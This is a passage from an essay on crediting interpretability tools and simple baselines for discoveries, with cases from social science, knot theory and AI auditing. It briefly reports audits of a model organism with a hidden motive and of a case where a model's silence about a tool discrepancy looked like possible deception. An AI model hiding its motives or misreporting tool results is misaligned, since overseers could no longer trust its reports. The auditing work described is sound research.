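| HypotheSAEs | 15 (0.69) | 15 (0.76) | 15 (0.70) | 45 | $1.29, 18 minutes |
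| NLParam | 5 (0.66) | 11 (0.58) | 8 (0.65) | 24 | $69.92, 15 hours |
| BERTopic | 1 (0.62) | 12 (0.65) | 10 (0.64) | 23 | $0.19, 3 minutes |
| HypoGeniC | 3 (0.65) | 12 (0.78) | 5 (0.68) | 20 | $11.02, 10 hours |

HypoGeniC predicted the Yelp ratings slightly better, but its strongest hypotheses, such as disappointment with the whole experience, nearly restate a low rating. The count of 45 is also somewhat generous because some hypotheses overlap. Six of the fifteen significant Yelp hypotheses are about bad service or rude staff.

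The comparison with earlier research is more impressive. A previous study of the headlines had also used a language model, and five of its hypotheses predicted clicks with an AUC of 0.59. Adding the fifteen new hypotheses raised this to 0.70, and all fifteen stayed significant alongside the old ones. Peng and colleagues report that the new hypotheses were also better than those the researchers got by selecting directly from the embeddings, without an SAE. This suggests that the SAE contributed something beyond the language model's labelling.

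### Where the sorting breaks down

One of the strongest hypotheses about Congress was that Republicans say "I ask unanimous consent". Sengupta, Marini and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation*, show that this is an artefact, because it is mainly the majority party that uses the phrase and 95 percent of the speeches in their data came from sessions with a Republican majority. Once they controlled for the session, the phrase lost its predictive power, and in sessions with a Democratic majority the relationship reversed. The hypothesis had passed a strict test on held-out speeches and was still misleading about partisan language. A follow-up, *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026), points out that the selection step works with any statistical model, so researchers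 can build in such controls, provided they first think of what to control for.

Sengupta and colleagues caught the artefact with ExperiGen, a system that uses no SAE. One language-model agent proposes a hypothesis, and a second chooses features, controls and statistical tests, runs the tests, and returns the results so that the first can revise the hypothesis. ExperiGen found two to four times as many significant hypotheses as earlier methods. Reviewers rejected fewer than 5 percent of the hypotheses it accepted, compared with 20 to 25 percent for the earlier methods, including HypotheSAEs.

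HypoGeniC, which had come last in Movva and colleagues' count, did better in this study. GPT-4o predicted more accurately with its hypotheses than with those of HypotheSAEs on eight of ten tasks. HypotheSAEs did better only on the speeches, which were by far the largest dataset. Half of the tasks had fewer than 1,000 examples, and the most likely explanation is that an SAE trained on a few hundred texts doesn't learn a very useful dictionary.

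Other evidence favours SAEs. In *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders*, Nick and Lily looked for unknown differences between the responses of several chatbots. They compared an SAE with a language model that read pairs of responses and summarised how they differed. With the SAE, they found larger differences, and across three leading models of 2025 it used 3.5 million tokens, compared with 25.3 million for the language model. One finding was that Grok 4 was unusually careful to clarify ambiguous questions. The later paper on the project, *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), reports that Grok 4 asked for more context 45.6 percentage points more often than GPT-5, the next highest model.

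But Nick and Lily also had some success with known concepts. When they kept only the relevant features, they could group news paragraphs by writing style or sentiment, whereas ordinary embeddings mostly grouped them by topic. (Neither approach worked for the sentiment of real tweets.) Peng and colleagues acknowledge positive results for known concepts and don't claim that SAEs must do worse there.

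Failures with unknown concepts are harder for defenders of SAEs to reconcile with their view. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an auditing agent an SAE and asked it to find a model organism's hidden motive, an unknown concept. The SAE did not reliably help. It had features for single habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the motive that connected them.

So an SAE is worth trying when the concept is unknown, though it may not beat other sources of leads. Much depends on whether the SAE's dictionary contains the concept. Someone might also accept the distinction between known and unknown concepts and still choose not to use SAEs, if they think the most important problems involve known concepts. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this view and respond with open questions in auditing, medicine and social science, such as which undesirable behaviours a model has that nobody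 has listed.

### Leads that nobody asked for

NLAs also produce leads without being given a question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues value this because, in the case of the Russian replies, nobody would have known what to ask. They think this is common, because auditors usually begin with only a vague idea of why a model did something strange, which is difficult to turn into a precise question.

Their second argument is that an unprompted answer is stronger evidence. If researchers ask an activation oracle whether the model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle can guess "yes" from the question alone. In terms of probability, the strength of a reading $E$ as evidence for a hypothesis $H$ depends on the ratio

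$$\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not }H)}.$$

A leading question makes "yes" more likely even when the hypothesis is false, so a "yes" is weaker evidence. If an oracle answers "yes" 90 percent of the time when the hypothesis is true and 45 percent when it is false, its "yes" only doubles the odds. An NLA that mentions Russian in 60 percent of true cases and 2 percent of false ones would multiply the odds by 30. These numbers are invented, but the researchers did find their own oracles suggestible. Simple rewordings of a question moved the scores by up to 10 percent. One oracle, asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, made up an unrelated story about memorable brand names. The researchers trained these oracles minimally, so better ones may be less easily led.

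The argument has limits. An NLA is first trained on summaries by another model, which the researchers asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at a given point in a text. They admit that this prompt "leads the witness", though it suggests only what kind of thing to say, not specifics such as that a user is Russian. An NLA also writes several paragraphs for every activation, so a researcher who reads hundreds of them will probably find a suggestive phrase by chance. If the researcher didn't start with a question, there is also no standard for what would count as a miss.

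To deal with this, the researchers read for themes instead of details and give more weight to claims that recur. They tested both habits on claims about the input text, where they could see whether the NLA was right. Themes were correct more often than specific details, and true claims were more likely than false ones to appear at several neighbouring tokens. Nobody knows whether these results hold for claims about what a model is thinking, which can't be checked the same way.

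Their example of the whole workflow is the case in which Claude Opus 4.6 reported the correct sum, 491, after a rigged tool returned 492. Automated tests had already shown that the model sometimes ignored surprising tool results. Here the system prompt said that the user could not see tool outputs but told the model to report them accurately, so its silence about the discrepancy could have been deception.

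The NLA's text suggested a more innocent explanation, that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then looked back at its own answer. The text mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave the wrong report, so the researchers thought the model was noticing the mismatch and had not planned to deceive. They then built an attribution graph, which takes more work and estimates how much each SAE feature contributed to a particular output. Features for "ends with 91" were already active while the model read the sum. When the model wrote the answer, it drew on both its own number and the tool's, but more strongly on its own.

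An experienced engineer might well have guessed that the model had computed the sum internally. The NLA added the timing, which gave the researchers a reason to investigate the innocent explanation first. But they checked it with another white-box method, so this case differs from the headlines. Without evidence from the model's internals, we can't tell the two explanations apart.

### How philosophers readmitted discovery

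For much of the twentieth century, most philosophers of science would have seen little point in asking how much credit a source of leads deserves. Reichenbach had separated how people arrive at a hypothesis from how they justify it, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, this distinction came to mark the limits of the subject. Philosophers thought that their job was to set standards for science, and that new ideas come from flashes of intuition, to which no standards apply. Karl Popper, who did most to popularise this view, left it to psychologists to explain how ideas occur to people. Reichenbach himself was less strict, since he thought philosophy of science should also describe how scientists reason. If the stricter view is right, a lead from an NLA has the same standing as a lead from any other source, however unreliable, until someone tests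 it.

In the 1970s, Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, treated discovery as a search through possible solutions. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that shortens the search without guaranteeing success. Researchers can compare two heuristics by seeing which one reaches solutions more efficiently, without having to explain genius. Simon and his colleagues wrote programs on this principle, and one of them, BACON, recovered Kepler's third law of planetary motion from data. The achievement was limited because people had already decided which data were relevant.

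Larry Laudan added a stage, the context of pursuit, between having an idea and accepting it. A scientist who pursues an idea thinks it deserves more work but needn't believe it is true. Anthropic's researchers were in this position after they had read the NLA's text about Russian but before they had looked at the training data.

Thomas Nickles made discovery part of justification again. In his account, a claim gains support if scientists can show that they could have derived it from what they now know, even if they first reached it another way. Some of the baselines that researchers run after a discovery provide this kind of support. For example, when a regression recovers a dataset flaw that an SAE had already revealed, the flaw becomes better established. But Nickles's reconstruction uses everything that scientists know today, so it can't show that anyone would have taken the simpler route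 at the time.

Nickles also argued for "heuristic appraisal", or judging an idea by how promising it is for further inquiry. Kenneth Schaffner similarly distinguished weak evaluation, which gives reasons to take a hypothesis seriously, from strong evaluation, which gives reasons to think it true. A hypothesis can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, a lead with a one-in-ten chance of being right is worth ten minutes of checking if the answer would save a week. A much likelier lead may not be worth pursuing if the check would take a year.

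Philosophers have found it difficult to say what else makes an idea promising. Norwood Russell Hanson proposed that a hypothesis deserves attention if it would make a surprising fact unsurprising. Critics replied that this standard admits too many hypotheses, because many could explain the same fact. For example, either a training fault or a bug in the software that serves the model would explain the Russian replies. More recently, philosophers have looked for standards within particular fields. Lindley Darden identified strategies that had helped biologists discover mechanisms such as protein synthesis. She recommends them only because they have worked before and may work again. William Wimsatt warns that heuristics also have systematic biases, and some philosophers now want general principles for evaluating them.

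An NLA or an SAE can be evaluated similarly, even if nobody understands exactly how it produces its leads. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) defends this approach for opaque neural networks in general. Duede argues that opacity is a problem when scientists treat a network's output as a finding, because they would then have to justify it by reasoning they can't inspect. In his view, opacity doesn't matter if they use the output to decide where to look and justify what they find there by other means.

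One of his examples is about earthquakes. The best existing theory predicted where aftershocks would occur with an AUC of 0.583, only a little better than guessing. Researchers divided the Earth's surface into small tiles and trained a network to predict which tiles would have an aftershock. It reached 0.85, which showed that the theory was missing something. They then compared the network's predictions with known physical quantities. Three of these, including the maximum change in shear stress, accounted for almost all the variation in the predictions, though geophysicists hadn't thought them relevant. The improved theory can be judged on its own physics and predictions, without trusting the network.

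Duede's other example comes from knot theory. Researchers used a technique to find which inputs a network relied on, and Duede grants that they could have found this out by trying combinations of inputs one after another. The technique only saved computation. This doesn't weaken his argument, because he wants to show that the result is justified. But anyone who wants to credit the technique also has to argue that saving effort is a contribution.

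He also suggests that a record of past success may be enough to make a source of ideas trustworthy for discovery, though it usually isn't enough to justify a finding. The case for crediting interpretability tools depends almost entirely on whether they have such a record.

### Dreams and lucky guesses

The German chemist August Kekulé said he found the ring structure of benzene when he dozed by the fire and dreamed of a snake seizing its own tail. If supplying the lead is enough for a tool to deserve credit, then the dream seems to deserve credit too, even though chemists shouldn't adopt dreaming as a research method.

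It isn't absurd to credit the dream for its part in the discovery of benzene's structure, and historians do mention it. But dreams aren't comparable to tools as an investment, because most dreams about snakes reveal nothing about chemistry. A tool merits investment if it tends to produce good leads across many problems, which one success can't show. By the same standard, one correct guess about a cause is luck, but someone who guesses correctly in forty cases out of sixty probably knows something.

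A subtler version of the objection is that a tool's success may depend on what its users already know. The nineteenth-century philosopher William Whewell thought that happy accidents help only people who are prepared for them, and wrote that an accident is only "the spark which discharges a gun already loaded and pointed". Kekulé had spent years thinking about how carbon atoms join. Anthropic's researchers knew how people assemble training data, so they could guess from a few mentions of Russian that some examples were badly translated. Perhaps a different hint would have served them equally well, so a good record for the researchers who use a tool doesn't by itself show that the tool deserves the credit.

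People who credit the tool for the lead can answer both versions, but they need more evidence than a list of successes. They have to count the leads that failed as well as those that worked, on problems they chose before knowing how the tool would do. They also have to find out how the same researchers do with leads from elsewhere, such as a language model that has read only the transcripts, or even plausible hints unrelated to the model being studied. And they have to include the time spent on false leads, since a tool that is right half the time can still waste a week if its mistakes are slow to expose.

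Movva and colleagues come closest to this. They fixed the number of hypotheses in advance, reported how many failed and gave rival methods the same task. But they tested whether the hypotheses predicted an outcome, not whether social scientists learned more with the list than without it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe leads that worked for the Russian replies and the misreported sum, but not how many other leads they followed during the same audit or how many of those failed.

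## Whether a simple method would have worked before the answer was known

People who credit a tool for a good lead should also count its failed leads, and people who say a simple method would have worked should likewise count the simple analyses that would have failed. A regression that confirms an answer in five minutes may be one of hundreds that someone would have had to try before the answer was known. The best example is a dispute in mathematics. In 2021 a neural network helped find a link between two properties of knots, and within days a critic argued that ordinary statistics would probably have been enough.

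### From a dozen measurements to a theorem

In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space, and two knots are the same if you can deform one into the other without cutting it. An invariant is a quantity that deforming the knot doesn't change. Some invariants are algebraic, such as the signature $\sigma(K)$ of a knot $K$, which is always an even whole number. Others are geometric. For most knots, the space around the loop has exactly one natural geometry, a curved kind called hyperbolic, so lengths and volumes in that space are also invariants. Algebraic and geometric invariants come from quite different branches of mathematics, and few results connected them.

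In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021) suspected that a knot's geometry would predict its signature. They computed invariants for about 1.7 million knots from a census and about a million random ones. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 300 units to predict the signature from about a dozen geometric quantities. On knots it had not seen, the network was right 78 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance, and never off by more than 2.

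To find out which inputs mattered, they computed for each input $x_i$

$$r_i=\frac{1}{|\mathcal X|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal X}\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right|,$$

where $\mathcal X$ is the set of knots and $L$ is the network's error. A large $r_i$ means that a small change in the input changes the error a lot. This is gradient attribution, and it singled out three quantities. All three describe the boundary of a tube around the knot, a flat surface that unrolls into a parallelogram. One side of the parallelogram runs along the knot and has length $\lambda$. The other goes once around it, and mathematicians write it as a complex number $\mu=a+bi$, where $a$ is how far the side leans and $b$ is the height. A new network that received only $\lambda$, $a$ and $b$ did as well as the original.

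The mathematicians on the project took over from there. In Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021), *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*, they describe plotting the signature against $a$, with colours for $\lambda$, and seeing a curved pattern. This led them to define a new quantity, the natural slope:

$$\text{slope}(K)=\text{Re}(\lambda/\mu)=\frac{\lambda a}{a^2+b^2}.$$

Re means the real part of a complex number. The slope is zero when the parallelogram is a rectangle and moves further from zero as it leans. For the knot 12a52, $\lambda$ is 27.72 and $\mu$ is $-1.28+0.51i$, which gives a slope of about $-18.6$. Its signature is $-8$, so twice the signature is $-16$. Across the dataset the slope was close to twice the signature, and a linear model that used only the slope reached 78 percent, the same as the network did with a dozen inputs.

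Their first conjecture was that the gap never exceeds a constant multiple of the volume of the space around the knot, plus another constant:

$$|2\sigma(K)-\text{slope}(K)|<c_1\,\text{vol}(K)+c_2.$$

It held up on several large datasets. The mathematicians then built about 36,000 knots of a special kind to break it, and some of them did. The version they proved is

$$|2\sigma(K)-\text{slope}(K)|\le c\,\frac{\text{vol}(K)}{\text{inj}(K)^3}.$$

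Here $\text{inj}(K)$ is the injectivity radius, which is small when the space has a very narrow place outside the tube. The gap can be larger for such knots. The proof does not use the network, which is why Duede chose this case to argue that opacity can be harmless in discovery.

### Davis's objection

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, responded nine days after the paper came out. Davis (2021), in *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, divides the project into eleven steps and finds a role for deep learning in two of them. The network showed that the signature was predictable, and attribution reduced the inputs to three. People chose the candidate invariants, invented the slope, found the counterexamples and proved the theorem. (Davis leaves out one possible contribution. The injectivity radius, which rescued the conjecture, was among the next most important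 inputs by attribution, though the mathematicians don't say that this is why they tried it.)

Davis mainly argues that deep learning is good at images and text, where there are thousands of inputs and no small group of them determines the answer. The knot problem had twelve inputs, only three of them relevant, along with a simple relation and millions of examples. Davis thinks that conventional statistics or a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, would have suited it better than a network with 200,000 parameters, but did not run either.

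The original paper partly concedes this in advance by listing stepwise forward selection, a statistical technique from around 1960, among the methods that can identify important inputs. The team preferred gradients because they were simple, flexible and easy to compute. In *Is deep learning a useful tool for the pure mathematician?*, Williamson (2023), a co-author of the original paper, recommends deep learning when a problem is hard because it has many inputs, not because the function itself is complicated. The knot problem had only a dozen inputs, so although Williamson doesn't mention Davis, his advice is hard to read as a defence of using deep learning there.

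### Trying the simple method without the answer

Davis's claim is about a blind baseline, a simple method that someone designs and runs without knowing the answer. A hindsight baseline, which someone chooses or tunes after learning the answer, is much easier to produce. So suppose an analyst in 2020 had the same table of knots and the same hunch that geometry predicts the signature, but did not know about the natural slope.

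There are $\binom{12}{3}=220$ ways to choose three quantities from twelve, or 298 if the analyst also tries singles and pairs. Stepwise selection, which adds the most helpful variable at each round, needs only $12+11+10=33$ fits to pick three. The number of combinations is no obstacle, because a laptop could run any of these searches in a day or so.

The type of fit the analyst uses for each combination matters more. A knot's mirror image has the opposite signature and the opposite $a$, but the same $\lambda$ and $b$. If the collection contains knots and their mirror images equally often, positive and negative signatures cancel at every value of $\lambda$ and $b$, so neither correlates linearly with the signature. A straight-line fit would have found $a$ and discarded $\lambda$ and $b$. Grünbaum (2022), in *Narrowing the gap between combinatorial and hyperbolic knot invariants via deep learning*,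 warns about this kind of mistake. A low linear correlation doesn't rule out a relation, and with many variables at once nobody can plot the data and spot the right transformation by eye.

With three variables, though, fairly crude methods can fit curves. The analyst could divide the range of each variable into twenty bins, which makes 8,000 cells, and predict the most common signature in each cell. With 2.7 million knots, a cell would contain about 340 on average. The analyst could also plot the signature against each geometric quantity, which takes twelve plots, or 132 if colour shows a second quantity. The mathematicians got the slope from one of those 132 plots.

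KnotInfo, a standard public table of knots, lists $a$ without its sign. An analyst who started there could easily have missed the trend, unless they thought to ignore the signature's sign too. The software that Davies and colleagues used does give the sign of $a$.

So Davis is probably right about the knots, but we can't be sure, because nobody ran the simple method before the answer was public. The network didn't save much work, since the team could train each of its models within several hours on a machine with one graphics processor. Computing the invariants was probably more demanding, and a simple method would have needed them too.

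### What later reanalyses add

The closest thing to a test came in 2024, from researchers who already knew the result. *KAN* (2024) introduces a kind of network whose connections are adjustable curves that people can inspect. One with about 200 parameters predicted the signature with 81.6 percent accuracy, slightly better than the original network, which had about 300,000. The researchers add that a laboratory at Georgia Tech got 80 percent from an ordinary network with only 60 parameters. In the 2024 reanalysis, $a$ alone gave 65 percent, and all three variables together gave 78.2 percent. If chance is still about 25 percent, $a$ alone provides roughly three-quarters of the improvement over chance that the three provide together, so a blind search of single variables would very likely have found it.

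Getting from the variables to the formula was harder. The researchers had software turn the trained networks into formulas automatically. The most accurate result was a tangle of exponentials, sines and tangents, which scored 84 percent and which no mathematician would have recognised as a slope. They came close to the real formula only after they assumed that the answer was one polynomial divided by another:

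$$\frac{4.76\,\lambda a}{3.09\,b+6.05\,a^2+3.54\,b^2}.$$

Ratios are reasonable to try, but these researchers had a published ratio to aim for. This part of the reanalysis is a hindsight baseline, so it is weak evidence of what someone who hadn't seen that ratio would have found.

Another of their experiments was closer to a blind test. They trained 200 networks on 18 invariants, without specifying which one to predict, to find any relation that separated real knots from scrambled data. The networks fell into three groups. One group learned the dependence of the signature on $a$ and $\lambda$, and the other two learned relations that mathematicians already knew. The test was still not fully blind, because the 18 invariants came from a project that had succeeded.

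The analyst in 2020 also had the big advantage of knowing what to predict. Davies and colleagues chose the signature before they trained anything, partly because it is easy to compute and takes whole-number values. In *Illuminating new and known relations between knot invariants*, Craven, Hughes and colleagues (2022) searched without choosing a target first. They took 53 invariants, let any of them be the target, and allowed up to three inputs. This made more than 700,000 experiments possible, and they had enough data to run about 199,000. They found few interesting relations that needed more than one input, and the examples they describe don't include the signature.

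This doesn't show that a blind search would have missed the slope. A result counted as a relation between several inputs and a target only if its accuracy exceeded 80 percent and no single input's did, so the original network's result, at 78 percent, would have been rejected. An analyst has to choose such a threshold before knowing the answer, though it is always possible to see afterward where it should have been set.

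### Where Davis's objection does not apply

The same 2021 paper has a second result, in representation theory, the study of symmetry. Mathematicians attach a graph and a polynomial to a pair of orderings of $N$ objects. The graph, called the Bruhat interval, contains the orderings that lie between the two, with arrows for certain swaps. For nine objects it can have $9!=362{,}880$ nodes. The polynomial, called the Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomial, is short but has a complicated definition. According to a conjecture from the 1980s, the graph determines the polynomial, even with all the labels removed.

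Davies and colleagues trained a network on about 24,000 examples to predict the polynomial's coefficients from the unlabelled graph. By Davis's account, accuracy ranged from 63 to 98 percent depending on the coefficient, and rose to between 95.6 and 99 percent when they gave the network a smaller part of the graph that earlier research had suggested. They then used gradients to pick out the 1 percent of nodes that mattered most. Swaps involving the first or last position were overrepresented among these nodes. The mathematicians hadn't expected this pattern, and the network's input didn't include which swap each arrow stood for. The pattern led them to split each interval into two pieces, a hypercube (a cube's equivalent in any number of dimensions) and an interval for one fewer object. They proved that a formula gives the polynomial from one particular split of this kind. They conjectured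 that the same is true of every such split, and checked about three million intervals without finding an exception.

Davis grants that the objection about ordinary statistics "does not at all apply here". There was no list of twelve quantities to try, and testing every set of nodes in the largest graph would mean checking $2^{362{,}880}$ sets. Yet a baseline built in hindsight would look easy, because someone who has heard about first and last positions can count those swaps, build the hypercube and check the formula without a neural network.

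The mathematicians had narrowed the search a great deal themselves by designing the network around known algorithms and choosing which parts of the graph to feed it. Davis asks how many such experiments they ran and how many worked, but the paper doesn't report either number. This matters because the network would have ruled out far more options if they tried a hundred representations than if they tried three.

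The lead has held up well. Williamson lists four papers that had already taken up the new conjecture by 2023. Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *An interview with Christian Gaetz* reports that in 2026 Gaetz, Grant Barkley and Thomas Lam proved the old conjecture for one coefficient of the polynomial. *Flip Combinatorial Invariance for flipclasses with small residues* (Esposito, Marietti and Paolini, 2026), which is about a related problem that is still open, reports that a manuscript by an internal OpenAI model, released in October 2026, contains a claimed proof of the whole conjecture. According to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, the manuscripts are at different stages of verification and some could have faults, so the conjecture may not be settled yet.

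That manuscript makes it harder to say what a baseline could have done, even if its proof turns out to need repair. In 2021 nobody could have given the conjecture to a model and gotten back a manuscript like it. The fair comparison for acknowledging a tool's contribution is with the methods people had at the time, but decisions about investment should compare it with current methods, because a tool that had no competition in 2021 may have plenty today.

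### Knowing the answer makes it look easy

Davis's argument for simple statistics depends partly on only three of the twelve inputs being relevant and on the relation being simple. Researchers learned both facts from the investigation. In 2020 an analyst would have known that there were twelve inputs and a lot of data, which is a weaker but still decent reason to try something simple first.

This slip is very common, and the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured it in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). Five groups of students read a short account of the war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimated the chances of four outcomes. Four of the groups were each told that a different outcome had happened. Students who weren't told an outcome gave a British victory a 34 percent chance on average, while those told that the British had won said that, on the same evidence, the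 chance had been 57 percent. For a Gurkha victory, the figures were 21 and 38 percent. Being told an outcome also changed which facts in the account students thought mattered.

Fischhoff then asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and in another experiment to guess what other students had said without knowing it. Both sets of answers were still too high. A critic who says of a baseline that "any competent statistician would have tried that" is making the same kind of guess. The critic can be sincere and still be wrong, since Fischhoff's students were largely unaware that the outcome had influenced them. Paul Slovic and Fischhoff found in 1977 that people did somewhat better when they had to explain how a study could have come out differently. A critic of an interpretability tool could do something similar by listing the other analyses that would have looked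 equally sensible at the start.

Hindsight can mislead a tool's defenders just as easily. According to *KAN*, the 2021 attribution put the most weight on $b$, which alone predicts the signature with only 43.8 percent accuracy. The attribution scores seem to point clearly to $\lambda$, $a$ and $b$ now that those variables have turned out to be right.

### A test for baselines

To judge whether a simple method would have worked, we can ask whether someone ignorant of the answer could have specified and run it, what that would have cost, and how many alternatives would have seemed just as plausible. If there are $N$ equally plausible analyses, each takes time $t$ to run and check, and exactly one succeeds, then trying them in random order takes an average of

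$$\frac{N+1}{2}\,t.$$

Analyzing the 220 triples of knot invariants at five minutes each would take about nine hours. At the same rate, Craven and colleagues' 700,000 experiments would take more than three years on one machine. Each individual analysis is much the same in both searches, which differ in how much the analyst knew before starting.

A baseline run after the discovery may still be specified fairly. For instance, Kantamneni and colleagues used logistic regression to recover the punctuation flaw in their ChatGPT dataset, and nothing in the procedure depended on suspecting punctuation. That makes it a better baseline than a formula search that assumes a ratio. Its remaining weakness is that they knew which of their 113 datasets to examine.

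For the Russian replies, the language identifier is easy to specify and run, but it is unclear how many other ideas an engineer would have had to consider. Before anyone had looked, an engineer might have suspected too much Russian text in the training data, a fault in a reward, or a bug in the software that serves the model. The identifier was an excellent baseline if there were five such ideas, but if there were fifty, each needing a day's work, the NLA saved weeks.

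We can't determine that number by thinking about it now, for the reasons Fischhoff gave. We would need people who don't know the answer to work on the problem and write down what they would try.

### How patent law handles the same problem

Patent courts often have to decide whether an invention would have been obvious before anyone made it. Under section 103 of the US patent statute, an inventor can't have a patent if the invention as a whole would have been obvious, before the filing date, to a person with ordinary skill in the field. Under the section's last sentence, the "manner in which the invention was made" does not count against a patent, so years of trial and error count as much as sudden insight. Congress added this rule in 1952, after the Supreme Court had suggested that a patentable invention must show a "flash of creative genius".

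In *Graham v. John Deere* (1966), a case about a clamp that let a plough give way when it hit a stone, the Supreme Court set out how to judge whether an invention was obvious. A court establishes what earlier work contained, how the invention differs from it, and how skilled an ordinary practitioner was. It can then consider indirect evidence, such as whether people had long needed a solution and whether others had tried and failed. The Court warned against using knowledge of the invention to interpret the earlier work, but still found the clamp obvious.

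The indirect evidence is useful in the case of the knots. Davies and colleagues remark that it is surprising that such a simple connection "has been overlooked" in a heavily studied field. Anyone could have used the software and the census. But others' failure to find the connection counts against simple methods only if they tried, and there is no sign that anybody had looked for the signature in this part of a knot's geometry. That nobody seems to have looked for years shows only that the question was unusual.

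*KSR v. Teleflex* (2007), a case about an adjustable accelerator pedal with an electronic sensor at a fixed pivot, comes closest to the count of alternatives. The Supreme Court held that where there is a known need and "a finite number of identified, predictable solutions", an ordinary engineer has good reason to work through them, and success is probably a product of ordinary skill. It rejected the lower court's rule that an invention can't be proved obvious merely by showing that it was obvious to try. The federal appeals court for patents limited this reasoning in *In re O'Farrell* (1988), and again after *KSR*, by holding that an invention may be obvious to try and still not be obvious if the inventor had to vary every parameter with no indication of which ones mattered.

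The search for a subgraph in the representation theory case is clearly beyond that limit. The knot case is less clear. The 220 triples were easy to identify, but nobody could have predicted that any of them would work. Even a small search needs someone with a reason to start it, and the test for baselines should take that into account. In the knot case, that reason was the mathematicians' hunch, so neither the network nor the simple method should get credit for it.

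Courts also know that warnings about hindsight do little. In *Patently Non-Obvious* (2006), the legal scholar Gregory Mandel gave mock jurors a design problem based on a real patent. About a quarter of those who saw only the problem thought a solution would have been obvious, compared with about three-quarters of those who also saw the solution. A jury instruction against hindsight did not eliminate this gap.

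The analogy fails in several places. A patent stops everyone else from using the invention for years, so courts have good reason to refuse one in a doubtful case. Researchers can be more generous in acknowledging a tool, because doing so doesn't prevent anyone from using it. The law's ordinary practitioner is also a fictional person who knows all the relevant earlier work, whereas a real auditor may never have heard of language identifiers.

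A more serious problem is that the law deliberately ignores how people arrived at an invention, while we want to judge how researchers arrived at an answer. The law's ordinary practitioner may use any ordinary tool, so if every laboratory routinely ran NLAs on every strange transcript, the faults they exposed would start to count as obvious. A legal standard would then give less credit to each discovery as the tool got better and more widely used, which is the opposite of what anyone deciding whether to fund the tool needs.

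Courts also can't ask someone who doesn't know about the invention to solve the problem, but researchers sometimes can, if they start early enough and keep the answer secret. It is too late to do this for the knots because the theorem has been in print since 2021, and any strong language model used as the uninformed analyst was very likely trained on it.

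## Why a tool can help a search without adding information

The natural slope is a simple combination of three columns in the table of knots, so the neural network that led mathematicians to it added no information to the table. Similarly, in the case of the Russian replies, Anthropic already had the fine-tuning data, and the mismatched pairs were in it whether or not anyone read an NLA's text. People who object that the tool contributed no information in such cases are right in a precise sense, and a recent theorem shows what follows from that.

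### The Pando bound

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by a hidden rule that uses one to four of ten listed facts. An evaluator sees a model's answers to ten examples and must predict its answers to new ones. Some evaluators also get the model's own explanation, which may be false, and others get the output of a white-box tool. The researchers wanted to avoid what they call the elicitation confounder, which is mistakenly crediting a white-box method for information that black-box questioning would also have revealed.

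They proved a limit on what the tool can add. Let $D$ be the transcript of questions and answers, $V$ the model's explanation, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new input and $Y$ the model's answer to it, either 0 or 1. Let $\text{Acc}^*(D,V)$ be the highest accuracy that any method of prediction could reach from $D$, $V$ and $X$, and $\text{Acc}^*(D,V,W)$ the highest it could reach with $W$ as well. Then

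$$0\le \text{Acc}^*(D,V,W)-\text{Acc}^*(D,V)\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,I(Y;W\mid D,V,X)}.$$

The last term, $I(Y;W\mid D,V,X)$, is conditional mutual information. It measures how much, on average, learning $W$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$ for someone who already knows $D$, $V$ and $X$. The unit is the nat, and one bit is about 0.69 nats.

The gain can't be negative, because a predictor that receives $W$ can ignore it. To see why it has a ceiling, suppose that an evaluator without the tool gives "yes" a 60 percent chance. Guessing "yes" is then right 60 percent of the time. The tool raises the estimate to 90 percent in half of the cases and lowers it to 30 percent in the other half. The best guess is now "yes" in the first half, which is right 90 percent of the time, and "no" in the second, which is right 70 percent of the time. The average is 80 percent, so the gain is 20 points.

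The evaluator's chance of being right is one half plus the distance between the estimate and one half. That distance can't grow by more than the estimate moves, so the average gain can't exceed the average movement, which is 30 points in the example. Pinsker's inequality limits each movement by the amount of information that caused it. Because an average of square roots never exceeds the square root of the average (Jensen's inequality), these separate limits combine into the single one above. In the example, the tool provides about 0.205 nats, which limits the gain to 32 points.

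The real gain may be far below the ceiling, though it is always zero when the tool provides no information. If the tool only ever moved the estimate to 55 or 65 percent, it would provide some information, but the evaluator would guess "yes" every time and gain nothing.

The theorem gives less support than it seems to for crediting only tools that beat simpler methods, because its best method can be practically any function, however long it would take to run or to think of. In Pando the evaluators have only ten answers, so a tool can still give them new information, as two of the tools did. But if an evaluator has the model's weights, as a laboratory auditing its own model does, those weights determine the answer to every input (leaving aside any randomness in sampling). No uncertainty about $Y$ remains, so the conditional information is zero for every possible $W$. Similarly, a dataset determines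 whether it contains mismatched pairs. The theorem is still true for someone who has the model or the data, but an excellent tool and a broken one both score zero.

### Being told "83"

In *A Tale of Two Sieves*, Pomerance (1996) recalls a problem from a school mathematics contest around 1960 that gave contestants five minutes to factor 8,051 without a calculator. The answer is 83 × 97. Because 8,051 determines its own factors, the hint "83" adds no information, and a reasoner with unlimited computing power would gain nothing from it.

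The hint would save a schoolchild a lot of work. Dividing by the primes in order (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) takes twenty-three divisions to reach 83, while a child who has heard the hint needs only one. The child doesn't need to trust whoever gave the hint, because the division shows whether it is right.

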